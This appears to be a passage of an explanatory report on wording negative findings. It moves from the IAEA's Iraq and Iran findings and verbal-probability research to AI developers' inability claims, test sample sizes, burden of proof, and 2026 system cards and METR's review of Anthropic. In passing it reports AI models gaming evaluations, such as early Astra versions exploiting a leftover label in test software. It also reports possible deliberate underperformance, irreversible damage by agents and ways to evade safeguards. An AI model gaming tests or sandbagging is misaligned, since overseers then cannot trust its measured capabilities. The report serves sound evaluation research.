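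An inspector would have written that there was no evidence of weapons work after 2003. The council went further and claimed that the work had stopped. Policymakers find the council's claim more useful because they don't have to work out what finding nothing implies. But they must trust the council's reasoning, and most of the evidence was secret.

Readers can also easily mistake a confidence level for a probability. The two are different, since an analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. The council used confidence levels to describe the quality of the information and how far the subject allowed a solid judgment, and it warned that even a high-confidence judgment could be wrong. To avoid confusion, US intelligence rules have barred analysts since 2015 from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

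High confidence had been a poor guide before. In 2005 the same agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Their October 2002 estimate on Iraq expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its nuclear program, and also that the agencies were "not detecting portions" of its weapons programs.

The 2007 judgment seems to have been largely right. In 2015 the IAEA also dated the end of Iran's coordinated effort to 2003, though it believed some modeling continued until 2009.

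The problem was how the estimate defined a program. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret work on uranium, and excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared. But enriching uranium is usually the hardest part of building a bomb, and Iran was doing it openly. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told senators in February 2008 that he would have worded the estimate differently, because the part Iran had halted was perhaps the least significant.

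The Iranian and U.S. governments each interpreted the 2007 U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran as support for their own position. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called it a victory for Iran. President Bush called it a warning signal, because a country that had halted a secret program could start it again.

### How readers understand probability words

Intelligence officials discovered early that colleagues could approve the same phrase but understand it differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA's Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor, but a State Department official had understood them to be much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

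Publishing definitions does not solve this. The UN's climate panel, for example, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90 percent. David Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, tested how people in 24 countries understood sentences from the panel's reports. Readers gave probabilities closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended. They did better when the numerical range appeared beside the words.

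In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with the US intelligence agencies' official scale, on which "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Their 924 participants' answers matched the scale 32 percent of the time without any explanation, and 66 percent of the time with the range in brackets after each phrase. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when the reader hovered over the phrase, made no substantial difference.

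Phrases that stand for the same probability can also lead readers to different conclusions. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999), Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked people whether they would recommend a medical treatment. About nine in ten did so when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when its effect was "quite uncertain", even though people gave the two phrases similar numerical values. "No proof of a weapons effort" and "cannot rule out a weapons effort" probably differ in the same way. Both could describe a 10 percent chance, but the first seems to clear the country and the second to accuse it.

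### Numbers and words compared

Percentages also keep information that a word like "likely" loses. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 percentage forecasts of political events and rounded them to the few categories that common phrases allow. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that national security professionals who were given estimates as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. This runs against the common worry that numbers make a guess look scientific and encourage leaders to take risks. But when people had to produce the estimates themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, particularly among the least accurate.

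These results support using numerical probabilities in forecasts, but inspectors face further difficulties. Forecasters learn within months whether they were right and can adjust, whereas inspectors seldom find out about the secret programs they missed. A figure of 90 percent for Iraq would have been mainly opinion, as was the word "plausible".

Stating a probability would also be politically difficult. If the IAEA announced a 5 percent chance that a member state had a secret program, the state would treat it as an accusation, and a government that followed the one percent doctrine could treat it as grounds for war. The agency would also need to choose a prior probability for each state, which means judging governments' intentions.

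The agency can avoid most of this by estimating its chance of detecting a program and leaving governments to estimate the probability that one exists. It knows its own methods better than anyone else does, and it can state a detection probability without accusing anyone. It could give the estimate as a range in brackets, which worked much better than anything else in Wintle's experiment. The agency already gives exact numbers when it has measurements, such as the 432.9 kilograms it had verified in Iran.

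### The March 2003 finding rewritten

ElBaradei could have included this information when he stated that there was no evidence or plausible indication of a revived program. The illustration below uses real facts about the inspections, but the percentages, the renewal date and the 30-day limit are invented, and the IAEA never published anything like it.

> As of 7 March 2003, the IAEA has found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq has revived its nuclear weapons program since December 1998. This finding covers nuclear material, enrichment and weapon design, but not chemical or biological weapons, missiles or Iraq's intentions. Since 27 November 2002 the agency has carried out 218 inspections at 141 locations, most of them without warning. It has also sampled the main rivers, surveyed roads for radiation, and investigated the aluminum tubes, the magnets and the alleged uranium deal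 with Niger. It is still analyzing company records, and only two people have agreed to private interviews without a tape recorder. If Iraq had built an enrichment plant able to supply a bomb, the agency would very likely (80–95%) have found signs of it. The agency is unlikely (20–45%) to have found a small team working only on bomb design, and it could also have missed weapon-usable uranium bought abroad. The finding relies partly on Iraq's own list of its former nuclear staff. With Iraq's active cooperation, the agency would need two to three more months to decide whether it can give credible assurance that there is no program. The finding expires on 7 June 2003 unless the agency renews it, or sooner if inspectors lose access to Iraq for 30 days.

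A Security Council member who had initially put the probability that Iraq had an enrichment plant at 50 percent could have calculated that it should fall to between 5 and 17 percent. A member who rejected the agency's range would have had to explain how Iraq could hide such a plant from these inspections.

The longer version would also have let Powell tell the Council that the inspectors themselves expected to miss a bomb-design team, and leave out the rest. But he would then have been arguing for war over a few engineers with no known source of uranium for a bomb, a much weaker case than the one he made about centrifuges.

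## How AI developers argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Before releasing a new AI model, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone cause severe harm, such as by building a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid. If the model does badly, the developer may claim that it cannot cause that harm, which is called an inability claim. The developer then has much the same difficulty as the IAEA had in Iraq. The model may have failed because it lacks the ability, or because the testers did not bring it out.

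AI testers have some large advantages over nuclear inspectors, since they can copy the model, repeat a test thousands of times and change one condition at a time. But what a model can do depends partly on who is using it, whereas a secret workshop is either in a country or not. A model may fail at a task when someone types in a simple question, then succeed when a skilled programmer gives it software tools and several tries. Drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training is called elicitation, and most disputes over claims that a model lacks a capability are about whether the testers did enough of it.

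### Where the inability claim came from

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: the objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

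In 2024 Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that an AI developer could use in a safety case. Inability means the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Control means it could not cause the harm with the existing safeguards in place. Trustworthiness means it could cause the harm but reliably won't. Deference means relying on the judgment of other AI systems that have proved credible.

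Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) detailed the inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood of the arguments, and because developers already relied on it, often implicitly. Some of them worked for a British government body that has since become the AI Security Institute. The institute wrote in its summary of the work, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, that the argument was good for models with low enough capabilities, but that confidence in it should fall as test results approached the danger thresholds.

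OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the new model in September, reports that Astra meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also retired its capture-the-flag exercises, the kind of test at the center of the 2024 template, because models now score too high for the results to be informative. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* warned of this problem in early 2025, mostly about biology tests.

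Developers still make inability claims about more demanding abilities, such as designing new biological weapons or doing AI research without people. Even a safety case built on safeguards usually needs an inability claim. In an example from the AI Security Institute, a developer that relies on safeguards against misuse must still argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

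### The cyber template

Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. They leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable. They state the limit on risk in words because they think nobody can yet measure AI risk well enough to compare it with a numerical limit.

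Their main example has four steps:

1. **Threat model.** The developer describes a feared attack by its attacker, method and target. Here, the model must not enable a technical non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
2. **Stand-in tasks.** The developer picks capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. A model that could give the feared help should score at least as well as an apprentice.
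3. **Test results.** The model scores below that level.
4. **Thorough testing.** The score is close to the best that the model could have achieved.

If a developer were 95 percent sure of each of four steps, and the doubts were independent, it would be only about 81 percent sure of the whole argument. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest attaching probabilities in later versions.

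Developers need to test only the easiest harmful attacks, on the reasoning that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This assumes that the same tasks are hard for models and people, and that the developer knows the easy attacks, some of which governments keep secret. Under the template, developers address this secrecy by working with national cybersecurity agencies.

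Developers cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release, with a plan to revise the safety case and take the model offline in an emergency. This resembles the IAEA's ongoing monitoring in Iraq. The approach can fail if the harm spreads faster than the developer reacts, or if the developer is reluctant to withdraw a product it is selling. It is also of little use once a developer has published the model for anyone to download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

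The stand-in tasks may not cover the real route to harm. Capture-the-flag exercises are popular partly because a computer can grade them by checking whether the player found a hidden string. A real attack combines many skills, and separate scores for finding flaws and exploiting them may not show how well a model can do both together. The pass mark is also uncertain, because testers set it by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do by themselves, and volunteers in a study may be less determined than criminals. A developer that wants to release its model also has a reason to choose tasks the model is bad at, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the choice.

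Test results depend on the set-up. Testers can let the model work alone, give it occasional hints, or run an experiment in which people attempt the tasks with its help. One set-up is rarely enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an autonomous agent from the model, and that agent might outperform the same attacker chatting with the model.

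The last step, showing that testing was thorough, is the hardest. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until the gains shrink and the model no longer fails for accidental reasons. But somebody may find a better technique after release and keep it secret. For example, a government with a private database of software flaws could train the model on examples the testers never had. Developers can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the dangerous level, though they have to guess how far below. A model may also underperform on purpose. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that every statement about the model's capability would then carry an error that nobody can measure.

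Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the argument have no evidence behind them. For example, they assume that they have listed every way in which testing could fall short. They call such uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases. Inspectors had the same problem in judging whether Iraq's declarations were complete.

### What zero successes prove

If a model with a true success rate of p makes n independent attempts at a harmful task, the chance that it fails every time is (1−p)^n. When every attempt does fail, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5 percent. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95 percent of the time. Solving (1−p)^n = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

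| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | about 35% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a model succeeds at a task 0.1 percent of the time, 1,000 independent attempts have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. A low success rate may therefore not stop an attacker who can run the model cheaply and can tell when it has succeeded.

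Many tests are far smaller than this. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports on AI agents that sometimes do irreversible damage during ordinary work. On one task, the most capable model in the study did damage in 5 of 32 runs and completed the work properly in the other 27. A single run would have missed the problem 84 percent of the time. At that rate, testers would need 18 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the damage at least once. The damage was accidental, but the same arithmetic applies to a dangerous ability that appears only occasionally.

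In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a negative finding as a formal statistical test. The developer names a success rate that would be dangerous and must then show that the model's true rate is lower. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of a missing capability relied on samples too small to support the policy claims attached to them. If a model fails all 100 trials, for instance, its developer cannot claim with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is below 1 percent.

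AI developers also correct for testing several capabilities at once. Suppose a developer tests ten, accepts a 5 percent risk of wrongly clearing the model on each, and the model is exactly at the danger rate on all ten. The chance of wrongly clearing it on at least one is about 40 percent. To keep the overall risk at 5 percent with a danger rate of 1 percent, the developer needs 528 clean trials per capability instead of 299.

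A strict test can also fail a safe model. If the danger rate is 1 percent and the model's true rate is 0.1 percent, the model has about a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials, and so of failing a test that allows no successes. Running 473 trials and allowing one success gives the same protection, but would fail that model only about 8 percent of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi suggest checking the running total and stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which takes up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

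Kaur (2026), writing from the research arm of a security company, argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result, meaning a test with no harmful answers, is stronger evidence about common harms than about rare ones. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known test set, favors a harmful-answer rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent by about 14 to 1, but favors 0.05 percent over 0.1 percent by only 1.3 to 1. Kaur checked eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

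Kaur also finds that at the 1 percent rate, a clean result is stronger evidence about the model's safety than a single observed failure. At that rate, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers, so seeing only one also suggests that the rate is lower.

Better attempts can replace many more attempts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of skilled attackers would succeed 90 percent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. A single failure by the team favors safety by nine to one, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would in the 0.1 percent example. But testers can measure the 90 percent figure only by trying their methods on models they already know to be dangerous. That figure is the detection probability, and as with any empty search, the remaining probability that the model is dangerous also depends on the prior.

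### Why the bound covers only the test

The 3/n rule assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the ones the developer is worried about. Three thousand attempts at one puzzle are weak evidence about other puzzles. If testers give a model 100 puzzles 30 times each, and it tends to solve a given puzzle either every time or never, they have closer to 100 trials than 3,000. The bound for new puzzles of the same type is then nearer 3 percent than 0.1 percent.

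The bound also holds only for the elicitation methods that the testers used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored only 5 percent on the CyberSecEval 2 test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. The Naptime project then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. Its score rose to 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent with several attempts. More trials under the original conditions would only have made the 5 percent estimate more precise.

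Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure is weak evidence that it doesn't, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the model's best performance. The model might also learn a missing skill from the material it is given during a task.

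They are most worried about a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, since it might use abilities that no tester had found. Further training can bring out a skill that people can demonstrate, but this excludes any kind of attack that humans haven't discovered. They also doubt that tests can predict the next model's abilities, because the milder warning signs that developers hope to see first could appear at the same time as the dangerous ability.

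The main reply is that, to rule out misuse, a developer only needs to know the most that a particular group of attackers could get out of a model, not the most it could ever do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that this depends on how the attackers' labor and skills compare with the testers'. A team of 100 full-time testers probably outnumbers the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and each tester is probably more skilled. If such a team fails to elicit a dangerous capability, the terrorists probably would too.

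Better tools for drawing out a model's capabilities will appear after release, but the testers can read the same published research as terrorists. Redwood Research therefore proposes repeating the tests as methods improve. If a later test reveals a dangerous capability, the developer can respond as long as the model is still on its own servers. This does not work for a model that anyone can download, because the testers would have to anticipate, before release, what the whole research community will discover over the following years.

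Barnett and Thiergart accept much of this. They say that tests could in principle assess misuse of an existing model if the testers were better than the attackers, for example because they had a version of the model that never refuses or permission to train it for the dangerous task. But these advantages disappear if someone steals the model. They also thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 were missing things, and doubted that testers could match a government's resources. Their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), proposed that regulators make developers list and defend all such assumptions.

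The Naptime result shows that one test in 2024 was weak, but a strong test may still be possible. The result also suggests that safety margins have to be large, since nobody could have known from a score of 5 percent that 71 percent was achievable. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is therefore most believable when it is limited to attackers with modest resources, a model that stays on the developer's servers, and a short period. The claim is much weaker when the attacker is a government that has stolen the model.

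On models acting on their own, Redwood Research's view is closer to Barnett and Thiergart's. Testers often train a model on human examples to bring out its best work, but a model trained to copy people might do worse than it could, because it may have better methods of its own. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much effort and test conditions affect whether a capability is found. According to OpenAI, the security company Irregular tested Astra in closed environments without internet access. Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own staff gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, and set it to attack a hardened browser and an operating system. Astra broke into a version of the browser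 that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and into the official release after 12 more. It also compromised the operating system within 12 hours. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because the targets were different. However, even before allowing for the difference in effort, zero successes in seven challenges is consistent with a success rate of up to about 35 percent on similar challenges, at 95 percent confidence.

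### Two system cards from September 2026

AI developers mostly word their negative findings as conclusions, as intelligence agencies do. The September cards from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, contain several negative findings and one statement that falls short of a finding.

| Wording | Subject | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| "does not reach our High threshold" (OpenAI) | Speeding up AI research | The model is below a line that the company drew |
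| "does not need to be treated as Critical" (OpenAI) | Creating new biological threats | The company can do without its strictest safeguards |
| "falls short of the CB-2 threshold" (Anthropic) | Replacing the rare experts needed for new biological or chemical weapons | The model is below the line, "with some uncertainty" |
| "inconclusive" (Anthropic) | Running influence campaigns | Nothing either way |

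OpenAI opens its assessment by warning that its tests give "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because more prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. This is also Barnett and Thiergart's main point. A few paragraphs later, the company reports that Astra fell short on all four of its current tests for Critical biological ability, and that it "therefore" need not treat the model as Critical. A lower bound alone doesn't support that conclusion, which also requires a judgment that better elicitation would not have closed the gap.

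| Test for Critical biological ability | Pass mark | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a virus of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra came close to the pass mark on the first test and fell well short on the others. The 3/n rule doesn't apply here because the results are scores, not counts of successes. The larger doubt is about what the pass marks mean. OpenAI calls them preliminary and says those for the three new tests were difficult to set. It drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests also cover only one obstacle, biological design, while the Critical threshold concerns whether a model can help an expert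 create a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without people. Failure at a necessary step would still be reassuring if these tests measure that step well.

OpenAI did deal carefully with one kind of weak elicitation. Its models refuse some dangerous questions, which makes them look less capable than they are. Astra scored 63 percent on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge with a pass mark of 80 percent. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. A developer that ignored refusals would have recorded a score well below the pass mark, even though the model may well have been able to pass.

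A surprising zero from a stronger model is a good reason to examine the test before treating the score as strong evidence of inability. Astra scored zero at picking out the one protein in each group of five that would bind to its target, although the previous model had scored 7.6 percent. OpenAI dropped the test, partly because it found that some earlier versions of Astra had used a label left in the test software to work out how many correct answers to expect.

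Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, explicitly states a doubt about its main biological finding. The company had been more worried in June, when it called the same finding for the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Neither statement includes a number, so readers cannot tell how much the doubt changed between June and September. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, so the company's case did not rest only on the model lacking the capability.

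Anthropic assesses its models' ability to do AI research by comparing them with people. In July it wrote that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold and was "not close to substituting for" its research staff. In September it said Mythos 5.1 was well below its human researchers and engineers. Such comparisons are easier for outsiders to picture than test scores, but they rely heavily on the judgment of the company's own staff.

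The "inconclusive" result came from a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals, which scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic discounted the score because the test seemed saturated and because the model was trying to influence simulated people. Both are fair reasons to doubt that the model could manipulate real people. But if a developer would accept a low score as reassuring and dismiss a high one as inconclusive, the test can never count as evidence of danger. OpenAI, by contrast, treated Astra as High in biological ability as a precaution after it passed three of four tests for that level, even though two of them may have been saturated.

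OpenAI had also used weaker wording in August, when it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its next model. A developer who writes this withdraws the claim that the model lacks these capabilities without claiming that it has them, and can honestly do so long before anyone has seen the model succeed.

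## Who must prove what when an AI capability cannot be ruled out

Sometimes tests show neither that an AI model is dangerous nor that it falls far short of dangerous. Somebody then has to decide whether developers should treat the model as safe until tests show danger, or as dangerous until they have ruled the danger out.

The two standards give different answers only when the results are inconclusive. Suppose developers test 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous, and get these invented results:

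| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear danger | 5 | 0 |
| Inconclusive | 4 | 30 |
| Clearly below the danger line | 1 | 60 |

If developers treat the inconclusive models as dangerous rather than safe, they release one dangerous model without extra safeguards instead of five, but they also restrict 30 harmless models. The choice matters more as models approach the danger thresholds, because more of them are then inconclusive.

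### The case for each standard

AI companies mostly followed the first standard until 2025. Early that year Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation nonprofit METR, told Transformer that companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify their releases. This was reasonable while scores were low, since a model that fails a biology test is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon.

The first standard also gives people a specific claim to debate. Other testers can repeat a successful attack, and engineers can try to prevent it, but nobody can answer a general suspicion that a model might do something terrible. Precautions can also do harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an update before the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged that the model's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

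This standard rewards weak testing, because a developer that tests carelessly finds less danger and can release its models more freely. Under the second standard, a careless test rules nothing out, so the developer has a reason to test thoroughly. This is probably the best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers. They also hold the evidence, and some of the possible harms are irreversible. Drug companies already bear this kind of burden, since they must show regulators that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it.

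Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers list and defend the assumptions behind their tests, which would put the burden of proof on developers by law. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a narrower version. In February 2026, it wrote that its policy required an "affirmative case" once its models crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company had to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing unintended goals and explain how it had reduced them.

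The main objection to requiring developers to prove that a model lacks a capability is that such proof may be impossible. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests can never put an upper limit on what a model can do, every developer would fail, however harmless its model was. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's research director, wrote in August 2024 that it was "not yet possible to build full safety cases" for models much more advanced than those available then, according to Transformer. If every model fails, the result doesn't help distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and a developer gains little by disclosing more.

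Developers can avoid part of this problem by arguing that their safeguards work, which outsiders can test, rather than that the model is incapable. But they then have to prove another negative, that nobody can get around the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for hacking help that used known kinds of trickery, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 of these requests still got past Astra's own refusals, and OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitoring to catch them.

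The other answer is to require less than certainty, and the standard should depend on what happens to a model that fails. Suppose a dangerous model would cause 1,000 units of harm, and a safeguard that prevents this would cause 5. The safeguard is worth adding if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 0.5 percent. If no safeguard would work, and withholding the model would cause 200 units of harm, withholding it is worthwhile only above 20 percent. A developer can therefore add a filter on biology questions because of a fairly small doubt, whereas the United States needed much stronger evidence to act on its doubts about Iraq by invading.

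Some people might think the possible harm is great enough to justify a standard that no advanced model could meet. Such a standard would amount to a ban on advanced models, and its supporters should defend it as a ban.

### Acting on doubt in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. Otherwise it needed stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

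Anthropic had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need stricter safeguards. Its next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some stand-in weapons tasks, according to Anthropic's report on its safeguards decision. The company released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards, while stating that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying the company did not know the model was risky but "we can't rule it out".

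The safeguards included filters that screened questions and answers for a narrow class of weapons information, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic acted early partly to practice running these protections before it needed them. It said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so the model could still, in principle, be cleared. Anthropic could therefore restrict Opus 4 without having to claim that the model could help a terrorist.

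OpenAI made a similar choice that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer. It treated the model as High in biological capability, the category for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

By 2026 the two companies worded their tests quite differently, even though both had acted on doubt:

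| Rule | What triggers stricter treatment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic on weapons, May 2025 | The company has not determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold |
| OpenAI on Critical cyber capability, 2026 | The model "can" find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
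| Anthropic on the pace of AI research, 2026 | The company will "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace, with automation plausibly a substantial cause |

OpenAI's definition is about what a model can do, so by itself it leaves the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous. In practice, the company acted before anyone had met that burden. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

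On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, it would have developed a Critical model under its older controls for another 25 days.

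### Anthropic's threshold and METR's redacted evidence

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can reach its threshold for AI research. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company as a whole to make as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason and the trend is likely to speed up further.

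On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing was about where the company's research is going, not about that particular model.

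Anthropic had a good reason to count expectations, because benchmarks measure finished models. By the time scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened to it.

METR had been studying the same question inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff to the work between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

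METR's main analysis used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

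The estimate of 1.9 does not quite show that the pace has doubled, but it clearly does not rule out a doubling either, because the interval extends well past two. Whether to treat the pace as having doubled therefore depends on which side has the burden of proof.

Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how much can depend on the wording of such a result. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under 2 and added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it that the company thought it might already have exceeded a factor of 2.

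In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read her colleagues' later assessment, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

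According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, much like the IAEA's for asking South Africa to destroy its bomb archive, but South Africa could not edit the IAEA's report.

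METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to say whether its findings depended on what was missing. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the sort of evidence an outsider would need to judge a threshold that Anthropic met on the basis of expectations.

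It is also unclear how much changes now that Anthropic has met the threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version includes plans to record critical AI development work and to use AI to look for suspicious behavior by both people and models. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In November the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. A company will find it easier to admit that it has met a threshold when doing so does not oblige it to pause development.

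### A cyber test that lasted one model generation

A developer can avoid some of these arguments about wording by running a model against a clear target and seeing whether it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months designing, building and securing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in during every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

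| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
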